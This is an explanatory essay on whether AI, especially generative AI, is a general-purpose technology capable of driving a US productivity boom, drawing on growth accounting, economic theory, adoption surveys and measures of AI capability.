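# AI as a general-purpose technology and the case for a productivity boom

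## Productivity growth and the argument for AI

A general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and many economists now put artificial intelligence (AI) in the same class. Most of the current interest is in generative AI, meaning models that produce text, code, images or actions in response to instructions, such as those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Long stretches of faster growth followed the earlier technologies, and some economists conclude that AI is the most likely source of the next one. They expect a productivity boom, in which yearly labour productivity growth stays about one percentage point or more above its earlier trend for around a decade.

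Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Economists watch it closely because it limits how fast incomes can grow over the long run. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay for the US research organisation Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson (2026) quotes Paul Krugman's line that "Productivity isn't everything, but in the long run, it is almost everything", and doubts that the "almost" is necessary.

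*Productivity and National Standards of Living* (Cashell, 2007), written for the US Congress, expresses gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what a country produces) per person as the product of four ratios: output per hour, hours per employee, the employed share of the labour force, and the labour force as a share of the population. A rise in any of the four can raise income per person. Between 1947–73 and 1973–95, growth in US output per hour fell by almost one percentage point, from 2.30% to 1.33% a year. Growth in GDP per person fell by only about 0.7 points, because women and the large post-war generation were joining the labour force. That source of growth weakened once the share of people in the labour force levelled off. The number of people who can work and the hours they can put in are limited, but output per hour has no comparable limit.

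### Splitting growth into its parts

Output per hour of work can rise for different reasons. An accounting firm might buy its staff faster computers. Economists call this capital deepening, a rise in the amount of capital (machines, buildings, software) per hour worked. Or the firm might find a better way to divide up the work, so that the same staff handle more accounts with the same computers. That gain is a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

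Growth accounting is the method for separating the two. In its simplest form it rests on one identity:

growth of output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour) + TFP growth

The identity follows from a standard description of production, Y = A × K^α × H^(1−α), where Y is output, K is capital, H is hours worked, A is TFP and α is capital's share of income. Dividing both sides by H gives Y/H = A × (K/H)^α, which in growth rates is the sum above. Using the income share as the weight assumes that firms pay for capital roughly what it adds to output. If capital earns 40% of income, 1% more capital per hour should raise output per hour by about 0.4%.

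In an economy with that 40% share, if capital per hour grows by 2% a year and TFP by 1%, output per hour grows by 0.4 × 2 + 1 = 1.8% a year.

Statisticians usually add a third term for the skills of the workforce, since an hour from an experienced worker tends to produce more than an hour from a beginner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the US figures for 2025. Capital per hour grew by 2.3%, which contributed 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Changes in the make-up of the workforce contributed 0.4 points and TFP 0.8. Labour productivity grew by 2.2%, which differs slightly from the sum of the parts because of rounding.

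TFP is a residual, so it picks up more than technology. The Bureau says it also captures efficiency improvements, economies of scale and shifts of resources between firms. Even so, economists treat it as the better guide to lasting progress, because labour productivity also rises when firms simply add capital. If a rush to build AI data centres had doubled the growth of US capital per hour in 2025, from 2.3% to 4.6%, with TFP growth unchanged, labour productivity would have grown by about 3.1%. That looks like a boom, but the extra growth would have lasted only as long as firms kept adding capital at that pace. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer from the research organisation RAND, warns that a temporary surge of investment can mislead in this way.

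### What would count as a boom

Small differences in annual productivity growth compound into large differences in output per hour. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years at 1.5% annual growth and 32 years at 2.2%. After ten years, an economy growing at the faster rate produces 7% more per hour than it would have at the slower rate, and after thirty years it produces 23% more.

US productivity has recently grown at roughly those two rates. According to Syverson, US labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year in the 1995–2004 boom, by about 1.5% in the 2010s, and by about 2.2% since the middle of 2022. He leaves out the first years of the pandemic, when productivity jumped and then fell back, mostly because of changes in who was working. It is unclear whether AI has contributed to the latest acceleration.

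The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides productivity data by business cycle instead, which splits the 1995–2004 boom between two periods. Its figures cover private nonfarm business, so they leave out farms, government and nonprofits.

| Period | Labour productivity growth (% a year) | Points from capital per hour | Points from workforce make-up | Points from TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
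| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

A productivity boom would mean growth of at least 2.5% a year for about ten years, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. This is in line with Syverson's account of past booms linked to general-purpose technologies, which added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two. The current pace is smaller and has not lasted as long. It is about 0.7 points above the old trend and has continued for a little over four years. According to the latest official figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), nonfarm business productivity grew by 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, so only 2024 reached the 2.5% threshold.

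Productivity growth in the current business cycle is faster than in the 2010s, but at 2.2% a year it only matches the average since 1947 given in the same release. A boom measured from that long-run average would require growth of 3.2% a year, faster than in 1995–2004.

In May, The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) gave a more favourable reading, putting trend productivity growth at 2.5%, a pace that would rival that of 1997–2005 if it continued. Year-on-year growth has since slowed from 2.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 2.1% in the third.

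A boom is also hard to recognise while it is happening. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long spells of high and low growth, and estimates the probability that it is in each. With data through the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth spell was about 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on TFP. (The bank's TFP series adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, which the Bureau's does not.) The economists then reran the model using only data up to 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The results were also mixed, and labour productivity was again the more optimistic measure. A weak TFP reading today therefore doesn't rule out a boom, although the reading would be much the same if no boom were coming.

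### A higher level or faster growth

A new technology can raise the level of productivity once, or it can raise the rate at which productivity grows. The two are easy to confuse because a one-time rise takes years to arrive and looks like faster growth during that time.

The electric light bulb is a good example of a level effect. Productivity grew faster while homes and workplaces were adopting it. Once nearly everyone had electric light, output per hour stayed higher than before, but the bulb added nothing further to growth.

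A hypothetical example shows how much the two effects can differ over time. Suppose a tool makes every worker 10% more productive and takes ten years to spread. Productivity growth runs about one percentage point above its 1.5% trend for those ten years, then returns to trend. A second technology permanently adds half a point to growth. After ten years it has raised output per hour by only 5%, but it catches up with the tool after about 19 years. After fifty years its contribution is 28% and still growing.

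A productivity boom, as defined above, does not require a permanent change in the growth rate. One extra percentage point of growth a year for ten years leaves output per hour about 10% higher, and a gain of that size would qualify if it arrived within the decade. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, shows a smaller and slower gain. In that projection, AI raises the level of output by 1.5% by 2035, almost 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. The boost to growth peaks in the early 2030s and then fades, leaving a permanent effect of less than 0.04 percentage points a year.

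Economists who expect more than this usually argue that AI isn't a single innovation like the light bulb. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of technology with longer-lasting effects. The first is a general-purpose technology. Each improvement in the core technology prompts new products and ways of working, so new level effects keep arriving before the old ones have run out. The second is an invention in the method of invention, which makes research and development itself more productive. New ideas then arrive faster, which can raise growth for as long as the flow continues. Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both.

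The boost a general-purpose technology gives to growth may be temporary. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from ITIF, a US think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, describes a cycle in which growth is strong for 20 to 30 years once such technologies become good and cheap enough, then slows when nearly everyone has them and improvements tail off. On that view, AI would bring a long boom, followed by another wait for the next such technology.

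### The four premises

The full argument for AI as the source of the next boom, and of the benefits that people hope will come with it, has four premises:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. General-purpose technologies have raised productivity growth.
3. AI will raise productivity growth by more than any rival source.
4. Productivity gains are the main route by which societies obtain more leisure, better health and more education.

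One can accept some of these premises and reject others. If AI is a general-purpose technology and such technologies have a good record, that is a reason to expect faster growth from AI. This inference rests on a handful of past cases, so its conclusion is at most probable. Ranking AI above the alternatives requires further evidence about both. Whether the claim about leisure, health and education is true does not depend on AI.

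Supporters differ in how firmly they classify AI as a general-purpose technology. Syverson calls it "plausibly the newest general purpose technology". ITIF makes its forecast conditional on that classification, allowing that AI could instead turn out to be a very effective narrow technology. A narrow technology could transform a few industries and still add little to national growth.

The historical premise is that steam, electricity and computers caused some of the faster growth that followed their spread. The premise has to be causal because growth could have picked up for other reasons at the same time. It also leaves the timing open, since a technology can take decades to raise growth substantially.

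The comparative premise is the strongest claim of the four. AI's rivals include other new technologies, a better-educated workforce and more public spending on research, and a fair comparison has to measure them all on the same scale, such as points of yearly labour productivity growth over the same decade. Some economists think AI's contribution is already large. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, estimate that software products and software research and development supplied half of the 2% average yearly growth in US labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, and half of the 1.2-point acceleration since 2012–17. Software is a broader category than generative AI, and the period they studied includes years before ChatGPT existed.

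The last premise links output to what people want from it. When output per hour rises, a society can take the gain as income or as time. With a 7% gain, people on a 40-hour week could work about 37 hours and 25 minutes for the same income. If they keep working 40 hours, they have more income, and some of it can pay for hospitals and schools. IZA World of Labor's *Aggregate labor productivity* describes GDP as the resources available for health services, education and care of the elderly as well as for private consumption. It also calls high productivity necessary but not sufficient for high living standards, and gives South Korea as an example of a country that reached a high income per person partly by giving up a great deal of leisure.

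## What makes a technology general-purpose

Whether AI is a general-purpose technology depends partly on how strictly one defines the term. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, set out the definition that most economists still use. Growth models of the time treated all technical change alike, so they could not distinguish the microprocessor from "yet another electronic gadget". Economic historians, meanwhile, credited a handful of inventions with driving whole eras of growth. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wanted to know what those inventions had in common, and they proposed three characteristics:

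1. Pervasiveness: many sectors use the technology as an input, because it performs a generic function that they all need.
2. Scope for improvement: the technology keeps getting cheaper or better over a long period.
3. Innovational complementarities: advances in the technology make research and development more productive in the sectors that use it, and inventions in those sectors make it more profitable to improve the technology.

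The generic function of the steam engine, and later of the electric motor, was continuous rotary motion, and that of electronics is binary logic. People often fail to see in advance how many tasks such a function can perform. Before the microchip, few engineers would have described mixing fuel and air in a car engine as computing, but electronic circuits could do it once they became cheap enough. The price of a kilobit of computer memory fell from more than four dollars in the early 1970s to less than a cent about two decades later.

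Electrification is the standard example of innovational complementarities. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so managers had to place machines according to how much power they needed. Electric motors let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. Motors supplied less than 5% of horsepower in US manufacturing at the turn of the twentieth century and more than 80% by 1930. Part of the gain came from cheaper energy, and much of the rest came from redesigning factories around the new source of power.

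The definition has changed little since. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a recent overview of the subject, lists almost the same three criteria.

### Why firms invest "too little, too late"

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has one firm that makes the core technology and many sectors that use it. Let z be the quality of the core technology, w its price, and T the technological level of a using sector. The using sector chooses T to maximise

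Π(w, z, T) − C(T)

where Π is what the sector earns before paying for research, and C(T) is the cost of the research needed to reach level T. Innovational complementarity means that ∂²Π/∂z∂T is positive. In words, a further advance in the sector's own technology is worth more when the core technology is better. A rise in z therefore leads the sector to choose a higher T.

The core firm similarly chooses the quality of its technology, z. It earns the difference between the price w and its production cost on every unit it sells. A given improvement in quality adds more sales when the using sectors' level of technology, T, is higher, so a rise in T leads the core firm to choose a higher z. Progress on each side therefore encourages progress on the other, but each side pays the full cost of its own research and receives only part of the benefit.

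An example with two firms shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chipmaker chooses the quality of its chips, z, and a camera maker chooses the level of its own technology, T. Their combined gain, in millions of dollars, is 12z + 12T + zT, where the last term is the complementarity. Research costs the chipmaker z² and the camera maker T², and the price of the chips splits the gain evenly.

If the two firms planned together, they would both choose level 12. The gain would be 432, the research would cost 288, and they would have 144 left to share.

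Both firms invest less if each decides alone. With z at 12, the camera maker would choose level 6, because it keeps only half of what its research adds. The chipmaker then cuts its own level to 4.5 because its customer is less advanced. The camera maker responds by dropping to about 4.1, and the two firms eventually settle at level 4. Their net gain is 80, a little over half of what they could have had. Splitting the gain would by itself have halved each firm's investment, and the complementarity reduces it further, to a third.

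Changing the price doesn't solve the problem. If the chipmaker sold its chips at cost, the camera maker would keep the whole gain and invest more for any given quality of chip. But the chipmaker would earn nothing from better chips, so it would not improve them. If the chipmaker took the whole gain instead, the camera maker would stop investing. The net gain would be 36 in both cases. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's more general model, too, no single price gives both sides the full incentive to innovate. A contract that fixed both research programmes could solve the problem, but it would have to be enforceable, and the firms would have to describe products that nobody has invented yet.

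Other customers add a second problem. Suppose a car maker with the same costs and gains as the camera maker starts buying chips. The chipmaker now earns from two customers, so it raises its level from 4 to about 8.6. The camera maker's profit rises from 40 to about 78, although it did nothing to bring in the car maker. Every sector that uses the technology gains when others adopt it and invent things with it, but none has much reason to pay for them to do so. The shortfall also grows, since the chipmaker would choose level 36 if all three firms planned together.

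A large buyer can partly make up for this. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point to the US Defense Department, which in the 1950s and 1960s was willing to pay for electronic components well beyond what the industry could then make and took on some of the risk. The Bell telephone system and IBM did much the same as private customers. Many other firms could use the better components that resulted.

The makers of a general-purpose technology and the companies that build products with it take turns improving their work, and each has to guess what the other will have ready in a few years. A camera maker that can't foresee the next chip will design for the current one, which gives the chipmaker less reason to develop a better one quickly. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that such poor forecasts can slow technical progress in every sector involved.

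However, their model covers only one group of connected industries, and they infer the effect on national growth from it. The model explains why inventions might spread from one sector to another and why markets might support too few of them, but it does not estimate the resulting growth.

### A stricter definition

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, economists who study long-run growth, use a stricter definition. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, summarises their 2005 definition in four parts. A general-purpose technology must be a single, recognisable, generic technology. It must also come into wide use across the economy, have many different uses, and create many spillovers, meaning benefits for people other than those who develop or buy it. They count 24 such technologies in history, including the wheel, the printing press and electricity.

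A general-purpose technology must be a single recognisable technology, which rules out loose collections of methods that happen to share a name. *Position* uses this requirement to question whether language models qualify.

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar later expanded the definition to six characteristics. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) compares these with an earlier version. Three of the six require the new technology to complement the technologies that support it, those it makes possible, and those that transform society more broadly. The technology must also have a wide range of applications, start out crude and become more complex, and have no close substitutes.

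Cave and colleagues reject the requirement about substitutes. They argue that everyone accepts electricity as a general-purpose technology, yet in the 1930s it competed intensely with gas for the household market. But whether a technology has substitutes depends on the use. Gas could heat a house or cook a meal, but it could not run a telephone exchange or, later, a computer. Electricity passes if the test is how many of its applications would disappear without it. It was less clearly a general-purpose technology when most of its customers only wanted light.

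Neither the three-part definition nor the six-part one requires a rise in national productivity growth, although Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected one to follow. If they did, the premise that general-purpose technologies raise growth would be true by definition, and nobody could classify AI as general-purpose until the boom had happened.

### Some hard cases

Electricity meets every version of the definition, but even the clear cases meet it in different ways. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compare electrification with information technology (IT) in the United States. Electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries. IT improved much more quickly, with prices falling at least 100 times as fast as the price of electricity had, and patents and trademarks rose more sharply in its era. They also note that most technologies have all three characteristics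 to some degree. General-purpose technologies therefore differ from ordinary ones in degree.

The light bulb comes close to being a general-purpose technology, since nearly every sector uses electric light and bulbs improved for decades. But it falls short on complementarities, because better lighting let people work and read after dark but did little to help a textile firm or a chemical company invent new products. The bulb makes more sense as one of the many applications of electricity.

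The Bessemer converter, which Henry Bessemer patented in 1856, made steel cheaply by blowing air through molten iron to burn off impurities. Cheap steel went into railways, ships and buildings, so the converter affected much of the economy, but only steelmakers used it. Steel might qualify as a general-purpose technology even if the converter doesn't, and the definition doesn't specify which of the two to classify.

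Industrial robots have a narrower range of uses. In the 2010s, most factory robots repeated a precisely programmed task in a controlled setting, often inside a cage on a car assembly line. Robots that can sense and respond to their surroundings, such as self-driving cars, could be used much more widely.

In the early twentieth century, plant breeders learned to cross inbred lines of corn to produce more vigorous plants. The economist Zvi Griliches, who studied the spread of hybrid corn in the 1950s, called this "the invention of a method of inventing" because breeders could reuse the technique to develop varieties for particular localities. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought his description was close to their own idea of a general-purpose technology, at least within agriculture, but few sectors outside farming had a use for the technique.

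Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, put the two ideas on separate axes. One is whether a technology is general-purpose, and the other is whether it is an invention in the method of invention, as hybrid corn was. The first example in each cell below comes from their table, and the others follow the same reasoning.

| | Not general-purpose | General-purpose |
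|---|---|---|
| Not an invention in the method of invention | Industrial robots; the light bulb; the Bessemer converter | Robots that sense and react; electricity |
| An invention in the method of invention | Software for analysing brain scans; hybrid corn; laboratory mice engineered for cancer research | Deep learning; optical lenses; digital computing |

Some of these entries are debatable. Electricity could move down a row, for example, because laboratories run on it too. Lenses belong where they are because they were used in microscopes and telescopes as well as spectacles, and so opened up new fields of research. Deep learning, the method behind today's generative AI, trains networks of many layers to find patterns in data. Cockburn and colleagues put it in the bottom right-hand cell because it has the potential to be both a general-purpose technology and a research tool. They think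 only a handful of earlier technologies belong there, all of which had enormous effects.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that the First Industrial Revolution mattered mainly as a new method of invention. Productivity did not grow rapidly in the short run, but technological progress was faster in the long run. If Crafts is right, a technology's effect on research can matter more than how widely firms use it in production.

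### Objections to the concept

Critics complain that economists call a technology general-purpose only after the fact. Applying the label earlier is hard, and *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan, 2012) traces the difficulty to what inventors know. The value of a general-purpose technology depends on later inventions in other industries, which its inventor may know little about. Suppose an invention costs 10 to develop and would earn 8 on its own. Combined with an invention from another industry, it would create a further 20, of which the first inventor would get half. Developing it pays only if the inventor puts the chance of finding that other invention above one in five. An inventor who has never heard of the other industry may put the chance at zero. The transistor's first commercial use was in hearing aids, and nobody could have predicted its later importance from that market.

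Economists can at least observe how far a technology has spread. Jovanovic and Rousseau start each era when the technology reaches a 1% share in the median sector, measured by horsepower for electricity and by the capital stock for IT. This puts the start of the electricity era in 1894 and the IT era in 1971, decades before either technology had finished spreading. The 1% threshold is arbitrary, as they largely acknowledge, and it cannot distinguish a technology that will keep spreading from one that is about to stall. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that AI's pervasiveness is hard to measure because firms can build AI into almost any other technology. It also objects that the standard theory treats general-purpose technologies as arriving from outside the economy, and so does not explain where they come from.

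Lists of general-purpose technologies also vary. Some scholars accept only steam, electricity and computing since the Industrial Revolution. Others add the internal combustion engine and the internet, and Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list 24 technologies, going back to the wheel. Defenders of the concept reply that economists often draw lines through continuous ranges, as when they separate monopolies from markets with a few large firms. That is reasonable for building theories, but it creates a problem for forecasting. The short list gives forecasters three cases, which economists chose partly because their effects were so large. That helps explain why the historical record looks more encouraging on the short list than on the long one, which includes many technologies whose effect on growth nobody can measure.

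The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that economic history needs the concept of a general-purpose technology at all. In *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), he points out that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have large effects on productivity, while a felt-tipped pen has many uses and hardly any effect. He also asks whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to share a category. The pen fails the six-part definition because it has close substitutes, but the cotton gin is harder to dismiss. The theory doesn't rule out large effects from narrow technologies, but this means a technology can produce a large gain without being general-purpose, and Field's other examples suggest that being general-purpose doesn't guarantee one.

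Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested the concept statistically in *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (2004). Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so if electricity prompted inventions across the economy, patents from many different industries should cite electrical ones. Moser and Nicholas found that electrical patents were highly original, in that they rarely cited earlier work. But the later patents that cited them came from a narrower range of industries than the patents that cited chemical ones. Electrical patents also received fewer citations each, and the citations stopped sooner.

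This result is surprising because everyone counts electricity as a general-purpose technology, and there are good reasons to think the test is flawed. A washing machine patent doesn't need to cite the invention of electric power, and firms did not patent many of the changes they made when they rearranged their factories around electric motors. The categories are also misleading. One of the most general inventions in the sample was an electrical contact whose novelty was the chemistry of its alloy.

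Some defenders of the concept argue that a failure to find evidence can never prove that a technology is not general-purpose, since later research might find some. On this view, a poor test cannot rule a technology out, but the claim that it is general-purpose becomes very hard to refute. It is more useful to treat patents as a weak measure of generality, and to conclude that a technology is not general-purpose if no measure shows any sign of it prompting inventions.

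### What the label predicts

In the 1990s, several theorists built models in which a new general-purpose technology first slows growth and then speeds it up. The slowdown occurs because resources go into developing applications before those applications produce much. Jovanovic and Rousseau's data fit this pattern, since productivity grew more slowly early in both the electricity and IT eras than in the decades just before them. But these are only two cases, and later models do not reliably produce the pattern. When several general-purpose technologies overlap, the early slowdown from one can cancel out the later gains from another.

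The timing of productivity gains also varies. Crafts finds that steam, electricity and information technology all had large effects on productivity after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. The IMF (2025) cites his finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about six decades after James Watt patented his improved engine. Lasers meet the six-part definition, with uses in shops, hospitals, factories and observatories, but they fitted into the way those places already worked, and no clear change in national growth followed.

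The theory gives some reason to expect that a general-purpose technology will eventually add more to output than its direct savings suggest, because other sectors will invent things with it. It also suggests that firms will invest less in those inventions than would be best for everyone. It does not determine the size of the gain, since a technology could meet all three of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria and add either 0.1 or 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth.

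Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that economic models offer little insight into when the next big idea and its "productivity dividend" will arrive. Once people have identified the technology, the models are more useful because they help explain when firms will adopt it and for what purpose. Adoption depends heavily on how much each firm must spend on inventing new products and ways of working to go with the technology, and this amount varies widely between firms.

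## Whether AI is a general-purpose technology

Generative AI is a strong candidate to be a general-purpose technology under Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three criteria. It is improving quickly, and people in every major industry use it, although most use it for a small part of their work. There is less evidence that it has led other industries to invent new products and ways of working. Some critics argue that AI is too loose a collection of parts to count as one technology.

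### How widely people use AI

Recent estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from a quarter to almost nine in ten. The low figure comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Baily and colleagues put the Bureau's rate at roughly 17% in March 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives about 19% for March and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November.

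The high figure comes from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one business function (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Only 44% said their organisation was scaling it up across the business. McKinsey uses a convenience sample, meaning people it can easily reach rather than a random selection, and 36% of the respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

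Large firms employ most people and use AI the most. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) shows that firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of US firms but provide 56% of jobs. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculates from the Bureau's data that about 41% of these firms were using AI by early October, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees.

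The resulting figures can differ widely. Suppose a town has ten firms. Nine of them employ ten people each and don't use AI. The tenth employs 110 people, half of whom use AI for one hour of an eight-hour day. Then 10% of firms use AI, 55% of workers have an employer that uses it, 27.5% of workers use it themselves, and that use takes up about 3.4% of the town's working hours.

The national figures differ in much the same way. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by number of employees. Gallup's polls cover individual workers, as does the Real-Time Population Survey, which Nordqvist (2026) reports on in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*. Allen also uses an Atlanta Fed survey of senior executives.

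| What the figure measures | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | October–November 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | May 2026 | 45% | Nordqvist |
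| US workers who use AI at work daily | August 2026 | 16% | Gallup |
| US working hours that involve generative AI | May 2026 | 6% | Nordqvist |
| Respondents worldwide whose organisation regularly uses AI | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

Firm size cannot explain the gap between the 32% and 78% figures, because both are weighted by employment. Allen suggests other reasons why surveys differ. For example, executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI, while businesses answering the Census Bureau may assume that it only wants to know about substantial use.

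The measured adoption rate also depends on how the question is worded. Until autumn 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to uses that the old question missed, such as marketing and accounting. Since October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The new term has made little visible difference so far.

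Most people who use AI at work do not use it much. Gallup found in February that half of employed Americans used it in their job at least a few times a year and 13% used it daily (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). By August the shares had risen to 53% and 16%. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Regular use may be growing faster outside work. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8% in March to 19% in August.

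Use is also lower where much of the work consists of physical tasks that a chatbot can't do, such as helping a patient out of bed. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2025, 76% of employees in technology used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 38% in manufacturing, 37% in healthcare and 33% in retail (HR Grapevine, 2025). Within healthcare, Kent Applied finds that nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

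Robots could do more physical work. Baily and colleagues describe models that take in images and sensor readings and calculate how a robot should move each joint. But a care home would have to buy, install and maintain every robot it used, whereas it can give another employee a chatbot for the price of a subscription. AI is therefore likely to spread more slowly through physical work than through office work, even if the models are good enough.

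### What AI could do

Current use is a poor guide to how far AI could eventually spread. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024) tried to measure its potential in *GPTs are GPTs*, whose title plays on the abbreviation for both general-purpose technologies and the type of model behind ChatGPT. They took the tasks in each occupation from a US government database. Human raters and, separately, GPT-4 classed a task as "exposed" if they judged that a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse.

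"GPTs are GPTs" also separated tasks that need only a simple chat interface from tasks that need extra software built around the model, such as a program that lets it search a company's records. With a chat interface alone, only 1.8% of jobs had more than half of their tasks exposed. When software that existed or seemed likely to follow was included, the share rose to just over 46%. Some manual jobs, such as dishwashing and stonemasonry, had no exposed tasks.

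A task can be exposed to AI without AI being used for it, because the raters judged only whether AI could save time, not whether employers would find it worth paying for, regulators would allow it or customers would accept it. The raters also worked from written job descriptions and had to guess what software companies would develop. Baily and colleagues cite a warning from Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) that exposure measures depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. For example, a single assumption about software accounts for the difference between 1.8% and 46%.

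The evidence suggests that AI is pervasive in the range of work it's used for, but not yet in how much of that work it's used for. Even in retail, a third of workers were using it by 2025, which is unusual for a narrow technology. Yet generative AI is involved in only about 6% of working hours. Electric motors were at a similar stage around 1900, when they supplied less than 5% of factory horsepower. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, and a technology that later stalled could have looked similar at this point. But the exposure ratings suggest that AI could spread much further, especially if companies build the software it needs.

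### How fast AI is improving

Scope for improvement is the criterion that AI meets most clearly. Most AI models run on graphics chips, which perform many calculations at once. Baily and colleagues compare two such chips. One sold for $349 in 2007 and could perform 0.3 trillion calculations a second. The other sold for $299 in 2024 and could perform 15.1 trillion. The price of a given amount of computing therefore fell by about 98% in 17 years.

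Baily and colleagues report that the price fell by an average of 24% a year, continuously compounded. This is equivalent to a drop of about 21% from one year to the next, so the price halved roughly every three years.

According to Baily and colleagues, better algorithms also halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months through 2024. That year, Nvidia introduced Blackwell, a chip design that can produce text about four times as fast as earlier chips while using a similar amount of power.

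Models have also become much more capable. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could complete real freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges consider its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice as high as its Claude Opus 5.5. The index covers only work that people can do remotely, and the best model still fails on more than half of the projects.

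Some of this progress comes from spending more money rather than using it better. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* says that the computing power used to train AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Cheaper chips explain only part of that increase, since the cost of training a model also grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train.

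If a new model does twice as much useful work but costs twice as much to build and run, inputs may have to rise as much as output. Some recent models also take longer to produce each answer, which improves the result but makes it more expensive. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

Improvement could also slow as existing methods reach their limits. Baily and colleagues say that by 2022 developers were already getting smaller gains from making models larger. More training text also helps less if it contains little new information, as is often true of social media posts. Developers responded by training models for particular uses and giving them more time to reason, and the large rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index came after these changes. Progress has therefore continued so far, even as one method reached its limits.

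Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition requires a technology to improve over a long period. Computer chips have easily met that standard, but the design behind today's language models dates only from 2017. Nobody can be sure the models will keep improving for decades, but AI has improved for long enough, and quickly enough, to meet this criterion.

### Inventions in the industries that use AI

The remaining criterion is that AI should lead to further inventions in the industries that use it. Baily and colleagues list many products that build on generative AI. ChatGPT, for example, gave people a simple way to use models that had previously required some programming or a specialist website. Other companies have added AI assistants to office software, and Anthropic's Claude Code lets programmers hand over whole tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug. Some AI agents can make medical appointments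 and submit insurance claims.

Most of these products came from AI developers and other software companies. They are useful, but stronger evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology would come from the industries that buy it. A hospital that used AI to write the same letters faster would not have reorganized its work the way a factory does when it is redesigned around electric motors.

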